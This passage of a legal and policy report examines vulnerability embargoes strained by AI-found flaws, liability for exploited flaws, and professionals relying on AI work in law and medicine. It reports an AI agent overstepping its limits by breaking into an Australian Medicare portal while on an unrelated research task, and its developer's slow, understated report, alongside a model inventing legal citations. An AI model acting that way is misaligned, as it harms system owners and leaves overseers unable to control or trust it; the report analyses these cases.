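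Chainguard is responsible for the early release, even if Lorenc was right about the attacks. PHP's announcement left it to the PHP team to decide whether to release earlier, and the team could have told everyone to publish at once. Most site owners get PHP from a distributor or hosting company and could hardly have switched to Chainguard's version in six hours. Barnes argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. Chainguard's defenders can fairly say that attempts were already under way before 07:41 and that none of the confirmed successes dates from those six hours. The decision therefore did less harm than it might have, but Lorenc could not have known that in advance.

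The attempt of 17 October is the one event for which nobody but the attacker may be to blame. A member of the group may have broken the embargo by telling the attacker about the flaw. But the attacker may also have found it independently with a model, as Chainguard says its own researchers did the night before, and then the attempt could have happened even if everyone else had acted properly.

Finally, the fix was incomplete, and PHP had to release more patches in November, including one to finish it, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Making the fix complete was the PHP developers' responsibility, although the same mistake could occur in many parts of the code, and Dusch had warned in October that missing one would mean another release. The companies that found the flaw had an obvious way to help, by using their models to check for missed places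 before the fix was released.

### Why AI strains embargoes

An embargo works only if insiders can fix the flaw before outsiders find it. The PHP embargo lasted ten weeks, which would have been reasonable when finding a flaw like this took a rare expert months and a vague rumour did not help much.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how that has changed. Anil Madhavapeddy maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that someone had found in it with Claude. Before studying the proposed fix, he asked Claude to look for similar problems in the code. It refused because he did not belong to Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent built a working attack in under a minute. He then posted a fix publicly for review, which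 would normally take a few days. About ten minutes later, strangers were trying the attack on his website.

He concludes that an agent needs only a general idea of where to look, because a rumour narrows the search. He cites a 2024 study in which an agent running GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when given a description of each, but only 7% without one. Models have improved a lot since then and probably need less help now, but an attacker can still use a hint to decide where to search. The security researcher Bruce Schneier passed on the warning in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), along with the programmer Simon Willison's comment that existing embargo practices look incompatible with such speed.

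Madhavapeddy's own case doesn't quite prove that a rumour is enough for an agent to find a flaw. The strangers acted after he had published the fix, which gave them much more than a rumour, and he had already read the report when he found the related flaws himself. Chainguard's experience is better evidence, since by Lorenc's account it started with little more than the name of the software. PHP2Shell suggests that even if a rumour is enough to find a flaw, building an attack that works reliably on other people's servers can still take days. The CVE numbers were public for 23 hours before the release, and the video for part of that time, yet the PHP team identified no working attack. Dusch checked several of the supposed attacks that people were showing off online and found that they worked only on a specially modified system.

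AI also makes it riskier to share an embargoed flaw with many companies. If each of 100 companies has a 1% chance of letting something slip, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, compared with about 10% for ten companies. That risk was tolerable when most slips were harmless. If any slip can now lead someone to the flaw, the group has to be small or the embargo short. But PHP needed all those companies because its users depend on them for the fix, and the companies needed time to prepare it.

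OpenAI has drawn up a five-stage plan from its experience with PHP, under which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). The maintainers know which distributors matter most, but the plan can't stop those distributors from disclosing the flaw early. Madhavapeddy's suggestions include developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously, and having network companies block attacks before sites have updated. The PHP team did the last of these with Cloudflare. Blocking attacks this way seems the most promising option for software like PHP, because a few large companies can protect many sites within hours, including sites whose owners never update. But if the blocking rules leak, they can give attackers a hint about the flaw.

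Continuous release would also delay credit for finders. If a project ships fixes every day, attackers have more trouble telling which change repairs a serious flaw, but only as long as nobody announces it. Finders would have to wait to be named until most users had updated, and companies like OpenAI and Calif could no longer publish their announcements on the day of the fix.

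## Who is liable when a reported flaw is used in an attack

When attackers use a published flaw to break into an organisation, as happened after PHP2Shell, the organisation may want someone to pay for the damage. The attackers have usually disappeared, so the remaining parties who could be held liable are the person who found the flaw, the company whose model helped, the people who made the software, and the organisation itself if it was slow to install the fix.

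### How often attackers use AI-found flaws

Garrity counted 1,061 AI-assisted flaws, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3%. He gives a rate of 1.4% for all flaws in the first half of 2026. He counts a flaw as AI-assisted only if somebody publicly said it was and his sources recorded that, so flaws found with undisclosed AI help count as ordinary ones.

The two rates also measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of flaws that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% compares all the flaws that attackers began using in those six months, including old ones, with the number of new flaws published. Garrity's figures imply about 35,000 new flaws, and attackers used about 200 of them (0.6%) within a month of publication. AI-found flaws may therefore attract attackers more often than other new flaws do. But the 1.3% is based on only 14 flaws, so the true rate could be anywhere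 from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Evidence of an attack often appears long after a flaw is published, so the count of 14 will probably rise.

These figures are of limited use in deciding liability, mainly because they don't show how the attackers learned of each flaw. The attackers might have read the finder's report, studied the fix, or found the flaw themselves.

Google's September 2026 analysis suggests that many attackers study the fix. According to Mascellino, attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Attacks on flaws that the software's maker didn't yet know about rose only from eight a month to 11. Google's analysts think most of the growth came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had fixes, possibly using AI tools to compare the old and new code. They also found that half of the likely AI-found flaws let an attacker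 run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, largely because researchers point their agents at critical software. Google calls the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than a trend.

### The possible defendants

In the invented case at the start of this report, attackers compared the old and new versions of a file-compression library to find the flaw, then broke into a hospital that had not yet installed the fix. Suppose the hospital is in the US, its computers are down for a week, and the attackers copy its patients' records.

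Most of the lawsuits would be for negligence. The person suing has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A criminal's later act can break the link between the carelessness and the harm, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that hands out room keys without checking names can't avoid liability by blaming the thief. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of the hospital's loss would be purely financial.

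The attackers are clearly liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to break into computers intentionally. It also lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000 or if the attack interfered with medical care. But victims would struggle to collect a judgment from anonymous attackers abroad.

The researcher who found the flaw is liable only if she owed the hospital a duty. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from criminals unless their own conduct created the risk. She did not write the faulty code, but publishing instructions for an attack can create a new risk, so how she disclosed the flaw matters more than how she found it. Whether she or the model had the central idea makes little difference here. No reported US decision appears to hold a finder liable in negligence to the victim of a later attack.

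The model's developer is one step further removed, because its model helped the researcher and not the attackers. A claim against the developer would be stronger if the attackers had used the same model to turn the fix into an attack. AI companies publish warnings about such misuse, so the developer could hardly call it unforeseeable. The parties would more likely dispute whether the developer owed a duty to strangers and whether its safeguards were reasonable. Victims could also argue that the model is a defective product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a similar claim over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death, and the parties settled. Whether a developer must compensate the victims of a customer's cyberattack remains untested in court.

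The volunteers who maintain the library wrote the faulty code, but they gave it away under a licence that, like most open-source licences, supplies the software "as is" and disclaims liability. The hospital may never have dealt with them. It probably bought a product that includes the library, such as a program for storing X-ray images, from a commercial vendor. The contract will usually cap what the vendor owes. Many states don't let such a cap cover gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty update. The hospital can't sue the vendor under the CFAA, because the Act rules out lawsuits over negligently designed software.

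The hospital is the defendant most likely to pay. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group sued it after thieves stole their personal data. The state's Supreme Court held that the group had a duty to take reasonable care of data it stored on computers connected to the internet, and that the thieves' crime did not remove that duty. Courts in some other states have been less willing to recognise such a duty. The credit bureau Equifax had an even weaker excuse in 2017, because attackers got in through a flaw in free software for which a fix had been available for about two months. A federal judge let consumers' negligence claims proceed, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to settlements worth at least $575 million.

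### Three versions of the same attack

The likely result depends heavily on what happened between the discovery and the attack:

| Defendant | Private report, then a fix | Publication before a fix | Report ignored for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Very unlikely to be liable | Possibly liable; untested | Very unlikely |
| Model's developer | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless it ran the agent that published | Unlikely |
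| Volunteer maintainers | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Product vendor | Possibly, if it was slow to pass on the fix | Possibly, if it should have caught the flaw | Probably the best target |
| Hospital | Likely, if it had reasonable time to install the fix | Less likely, since there was no fix to install | Less likely, for the same reason |

In the first version, the researcher's report helped cause the attack, because without it the attackers would have had no fix to study, at least not that month. But she followed the standard guidance, so she took reasonable care. The causal argument against her is also weaker because someone else using a model might have found the same flaw within weeks.

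The hospital's liability then depends on how long it waited. Garrity mentions a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that recommends installing a fix in as little as three days when, for example, attackers are already using the flaw. CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies, but a patient's lawyer could cite this one as evidence of what careful organisations do. A month's delay that seemed normal in 2020 may look careless now that attackers can exploit a flaw within four days, as they did with BeyondTrust. Hospitals can reply that they have to test each fix first, because a faulty update can shut down equipment that patients depend on.

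If the researcher posts a working attack online before telling the maintainers, the harm is easy to foresee, and victims can trace it to her if the attackers used her file. This is the strongest negligence claim against a finder, though she could still argue that she owed the hospital no duty and that the US Constitution protects the publication of true information. There is little legal guidance on this. In 2008 Boston's transit authority got a court order to stop three students from giving a talk about flaws in its fare cards. Another judge lifted the order ten days later because he thought the CFAA probably didn't apply to a talk, but he did not decide whether the students would have been liable for any fraud that followed. An accidental leak, like Calif's video of the PHP attack, would raise the same question, but the free-speech argument would be weaker.

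In the third version, the researcher reports the flaw privately, nobody fixes it for six months, and attackers find it themselves. If the vendor received the report too, it can no longer call the attack unforeseeable, and a long delay after a clear warning could support a claim of gross negligence. Volunteers who ignored the report would be in a better position because they were unpaid and had promised nothing.

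The researcher could have published the flaw to press for a fix. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not there is a fix. Following an established deadline like this would help her show that she acted reasonably, but she probably has no legal duty to publish. A company that announces its own deadline and misses it may be slightly more exposed to liability, because people might have relied on the announcement. Garrity counted more than 150 Anthropic findings that had passed the deadline in the company's disclosure policy without any update. A victim would still have to show that publication would have prevented the attack, which is difficult because publication also tells attackers about the flaw.

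### Protection for good-faith research

The researcher in the invented case tested the library on her own computer, so she did not break into anyone's system. If she had tested the hospital's server, she might have committed a crime even if she meant well.

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department's manual has instructed federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify. The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop private companies from suing.

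Bounty platforms deal with part of the remaining risk through safe harbours, which are promises by the companies that join. Under HackerOne's standard version, the company treats good-faith research as authorised and agrees not to sue over it. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. But a company can't authorise tests of systems that belong to others, and its promise doesn't cover damage to third parties, so a safe harbour would not protect the researcher from claims by the hospital's patients.

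Neither form of protection fits autonomous agents well. The Justice Department's policy depends on the defendant's purpose and on how carefully they designed the work. An operator who tells an agent to test one company's website may intend nothing else, but the agent could follow a link to a supplier's server and test that too. The operator's good intentions would help, but a prosecutor could still argue that testing with an agent that has no limits on where it can go is not "designed to avoid any harm".

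### What changes in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. All three go to a national computer incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

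A researcher's private report doesn't start the 24-hour clock unless there is reliable evidence of an attack. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, manufacturers will also have to fix flaws without delay. The Act's fines start then too, and the most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who supply free software outside commercial activity are exempt. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use will have lighter duties and face no fines.

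The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that did not clearly cover software. The new directive covers software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically complex cases, courts can presume some of these points.

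If the hospital were in France, it could not claim under the directive. Only individuals can, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of private data. A patient whose condition worsened because the attack delayed her operation could claim against the vendor of the X-ray program. The vendor could not rely on a cap in its contract. The attackers' role and the hospital's delay in installing the fix would not reduce the vendor's liability to her, although national law might let the vendor recover part of the money from the attackers or the hospital.

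The vendor also couldn't avoid liability on the grounds that volunteers wrote the faulty library. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the whole product. This seems fair, since the vendor earns money from the library and can insure itself. It may also give vendors a reason to pay for the maintenance that curl's developers have been asking companies to support.

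AI could weaken one of manufacturers' defences. In most member states, a manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A manufacturer would have trouble arguing this about a flaw that a public model found overnight from a one-line instruction. No court has had the chance to apply the new directive to such a case.

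### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Suppose that in the second version of the case, the researcher's agent posted the attack online without asking her. If the patients sued her or the agent's developer in California, neither could avoid liability simply by saying that the agent had acted alone.

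The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so the patients would still have to prove negligence or another recognised claim. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The researcher could therefore argue that no reasonable person would have expected the agent to publish anything, which is close to the argument that the law forbids. Judges will have to distinguish the two arguments, and no reported decision seems to have done so yet.

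### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, using a flaw it had found by itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the portal, run by another body, Services Australia. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

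OpenAI developed and operated the agent that found the flaw and broke into the server. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. In the email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said that the model had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information.

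OpenAI used the channel for outside researchers to report a flaw that its own agent had already exploited, and Services Australia treated the email like any other researcher's report. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but it would probably have acted faster if the email had begun by saying that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal.

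The breach would not meet the American definition of good-faith research either, because the agent was looking for spending data rather than testing security. It is harder to say whether OpenAI committed a crime. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing, prosecutors would have trouble proving intent or knowledge. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution anyway, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

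OpenAI answered for the breach mainly by apologising, in a public statement on 29 September and then before a parliamentary inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties. No court has ruled on the breach. A claim for damages might recover little, since Albanese described the direct effects as minor. If Australia sued in California and the court applied California law, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the agent's autonomy as a defence.

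The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose large penalties. One recommendation is to consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed time. Another is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would rule out that defence because prosecutors would only have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, much as in a negligence case. The government has so far committed only to examining the idea.

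Tougher penalties could also discourage companies from looking for breaches like this one, which OpenAI discovered by searching its own records. The review therefore also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report promptly, similar to existing limits on how the government may use reports of cyber incidents. That protection seems worth having if it covers the act of reporting and leaves the company liable for the breach itself. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can work against companies this wealthy and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

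## Lawyers and doctors who rely on a model's work

Courts have a settled rule for professionals who use work that somebody else prepared. A student may research a legal brief, and a trainee may draw the plans for a bridge, but the licensed lawyer or engineer who signs the document is responsible for it. By signing, the professional vouches for the work and accepts the consequences if it is wrong, but does not claim to have had the ideas.

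Anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Judges have had little trouble applying this rule to filings prepared with AI, because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited decision exists.

### Citing cases that do not exist

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first well-known example. Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline asked a New York federal court to dismiss the lawsuit because it was filed too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it invented several, with quotations. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without looking up any of the cases.

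Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also made up. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after Castel threatened sanctions. He made the two lawyers and their firm pay $5,000 and write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

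In the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel compared AI tools to junior lawyers, law students and legal databases, and saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable one. But he said the lawyers had failed in their duty to ensure that their filings were accurate. He found that they had acted in bad faith by ignoring clear signs that the cases they had cited were fake and by making misleading statements. He indicated that a prompt confession would have made a large difference.

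The leading English decision, the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with two unrelated lawsuits. In one, a very junior barrister cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man who was suing his local council. When the council's lawyers complained, the man's solicitors called the problem "cosmetic errors". According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), the first judge could not establish that AI had produced the citations, but he still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay costs. The lawyers should have checked the cases, whatever their source.

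In the other lawsuit, a man claimed about £89 million from a bank. His solicitor cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client did himself with AI, although clients normally rely on their lawyers for legal research.

The High Court decided not to start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, although it thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough to justify them. It took into account her inexperience and the doubts about how well others had trained and supervised her. The judges also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to make everyone aware of their duties. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) explains that the court may ask in future cases whether those leaders did so.

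In February 2026, Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, imposed a much heavier penalty in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. The defendant's lawyer kept filing documents with false citations, even while answering questions about earlier ones. He said he had checked the citations with several AI tools, but Failla did not accept this as a substitute for reading the cases. Because he had repeated the mistake after warnings and had been evasive about it, she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge who had imposed such a case-ending sanction later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

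The client in *Flycatcher* suffered the most. It lost its case, although it had neither written nor checked anything. It may now be able to sue its lawyer for malpractice.

Sanctions vary with how lawyers behave after someone finds the error. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports on a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Such leniency gives signers a reason to admit errors quickly, which helps everyone else more than another $3,000 sanction would.

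### How much a signer has to check

Checking a citation is easy, but lawyers also use models for work that would take weeks to check in full. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which advises lawyers on applying their ethics rules to generative AI, says that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has a model summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate.

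The opinion also limits what lawyers can charge. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends fifteen minutes instructing a model may charge for those minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the result, but not for the hours the model saved. The client therefore gets most of the benefit of the model's speed.

Engineers have a stricter rule. In most US states, a licensed engineer may seal plans only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning they personally directed and controlled it. The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to require involvement from conception to completion, so reviewing and correcting a finished design isn't enough. Some states make an exception when one engineer takes over from another. In Florida, the successor must be able to show that they recreated all of the predecessor's work.

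If the ordinary engineering rule applied to mathematics, Khanna, Putterman and Song could not have signed their spanning-tree paper, because a model had generated the main ideas before they began checking them. They would have a much stronger case under Florida's rule for successors, since they worked through the whole argument and rewrote it. That rule seems more sensible for discoveries. A structural engineer has to be present early because many decisions don't show in the final drawings, whereas a proof has to contain everything a reader needs to check it.

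### When the model may be better than the doctor

Medicine is harder because a doctor who checks a model's work may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, against 74% for doctors who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Doctors who had GPT-4 could get better answers than their own but often didn't use them. Models have improved a lot since then.

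A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Both sides usually call other doctors to testify about this. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically negligent, because competent doctors make mistakes too.

Following common practice is normally a good defence, but it failed in a 1932 case about tugboats. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal up the US east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most other tug owners didn't supply them either. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care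 requires.

Courts defer to custom more in medicine than in shipping, but they sometimes override it. In 1974 Washington's Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. By the same reasoning, a patient could argue that a hospital should have used a cheap and proven AI model. No reported US decision seems to have accepted that argument.

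Suppose a model marks a faint spot on a chest scan as probable cancer, and the radiologist thinks it is a harmless scar. If she overrules the model and the patient has cancer, the patient's lawyer will show the jury the alert she dismissed. If she follows the model and orders a biopsy that punctures a lung, and the spot turns out to be a scar, the patient's lawyer will ask why she didn't trust her own reading of the scan. In theory she isn't liable in either case if her decision was reasonable at the time, but jurors already know the outcome when they judge it.

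### Experiments with mock jurors

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested one side of this dilemma on 1,334 American adults. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

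| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The same, plus how rarely the AI misses one | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The same, plus how often the AI's alerts are false | 49% | 73% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct alert, the share who sided against her was about 14 to 17 percentage points higher than when she used no AI. An AI that made the same mistake gave her little protection, since the differences from using no AI were small enough to be chance. A hospital that buys the software may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk even if the software improves their work.

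Statistics about errors helped the radiologist a lot in the brain-bleed case. An alert looks less damning to someone who knows that many alerts are false. The effect on the lung-cancer verdicts was smaller, and the groups were too small to rule out chance.

In a 2026 follow-up study, members of the same team varied whether the radiologist looked at the scan before seeing the AI's result. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked only once, after the AI had marked the scan. That fell to about 53% when she had also looked beforehand, though she missed the same bleed in both cases. Jurors apparently give credit for an independent opinion, but reading every scan twice uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

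Unlike these experiments, a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested the opposite mistake, in which a doctor follows bad advice. The 2,000 American adults in the study read about a doctor choosing a drug dose after an AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment. The patient was harmed whatever the doctor chose. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Together, the studies suggest that jurors are harder on doctors who overrule a model than on doctors who follow one.

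The participants read short summaries, heard no experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. But lawyers negotiate settlements by predicting what a jury would do, so even a rough measure of jurors' reactions can affect what hospitals pay, and perhaps how often radiologists order biopsies they consider unnecessary.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

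Utah is gradually allowing some AI systems to prescribe medicine without a doctor approving each prescription. The state can suspend particular rules for an individual company for up to a year at a time to study the results. In January 2026, it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. In the autumn, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The system treats only adults and can choose only from a list of approved creams and gels.

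Nolla's physicians check less as the pilot proceeds, but *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the schedule differently.

| Stage | Reported by ASCO AI in Oncology | Described by the state office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription in advance |
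| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI issues them |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% every month |

The state office says a company can apply to leave the first stage only if, across hundreds of cases, physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. A serious injury at any later stage sends the system back to full review.

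The rules on liability stay the same while the checking declines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) requires every prescription to go out under the licence of a physician, whom the state treats as the prescriber. Nolla must either carry malpractice cover that explicitly includes the AI's decisions or set aside its own money for claims. The agreement bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The state has relaxed its own enforcement of licensing rules but has not waived anyone else's claims, so patients can still sue.

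The best defendant for a patient to sue would probably change across the three stages. In the first, a physician who approves an unsuitable cream is in much the same position as any other prescriber. In the second, the patient may have used the cream before any physician saw the case, so a claim against the physician would have to concern a late or careless review. In the third, the physician never sees most of the prescriptions. The patient could argue that the physician set up a bad protocol or ignored warning signs, but the company that built and runs the system is the more natural defendant. No court has decided such a case. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a law professor there, said that courts haven't worked out liability for medical AI "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

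Suppose Nolla's system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month. The company says clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, so they might disagree with up to 40 of the 1,000. A 10% sample would contain about four of the 40, and the other 36 would go out under a physician's licence without the physician's knowledge. For mild acne, most of those would do no harm. Sampling is much better at finding a repeated fault. If a software update caused the same mistake in 20 prescriptions, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one. So a physician who checks only a sample can reasonably answer for the system as a whole, but can hardly answer for each patient's prescription.

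The early stages also give limited reassurance about rare errors. If the state agrees, Doctronic's AI can move to lighter review for a group of medicines after 250 prescriptions in that group. Even if physicians found no dangerous mistakes among those 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The state originally required only 250 prescriptions across all the medicines, then tightened the rule.

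In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answered the immediate worry but not the consumer group Public Citizen's objection to the later stages. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

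### Who insures the AI

Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic has what it calls a unique malpractice policy, which covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to cover any claims against the two state agencies involved. If the policy pays out as described, there will be money to compensate an injured patient without the patient first having to prove which person made the mistake. The state also allows the company to self-insure, in which case payment depends on the company's finances.

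The overseeing physicians' own insurance may protect them less well. *The Missing Market*, a post on the blog of the healthcare company Pearl Health, reports that The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, has no exclusion for AI, but that other insurers are adding clauses that often limit cover to uses approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and exclude experimental features. Utah can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system needs FDA review and has had it. A physician with one of the narrower policies could therefore be the named prescriber and have no cover for the AI's prescriptions. The AI company's policy might fill the gap if it also names the physician.

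According to Pearl Health's *Principals and Principles*, the American Medical Association's 2024 position is that liability should rest with those who require doctors to use an AI system, such as hospitals or insurers, and that developers of autonomous systems should buy insurance that protects their users. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them, but its reasoning is sound. A hospital can compare products and negotiate with suppliers, while a doctor whose employer has installed the system may have no way to refuse it. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), many states had considered bills on liability for harm from medical AI, but none had passed one that year by the time the tracker appeared.

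### Checks that no human could complete

Lawyers who cite fake cases have no excuse, because they could have looked them up. But we can't expect someone who signs a large AI discovery to check everything behind it. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds a message, reading them would take one person 7,500 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work.

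Lean can check the proof, and a mathematician can check that the statement Lean verified is the one in the paper, so nobody has to read the messages to find out whether the theorem is true. The second check is short enough for a person to do properly, and it matters because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would not support the paper.

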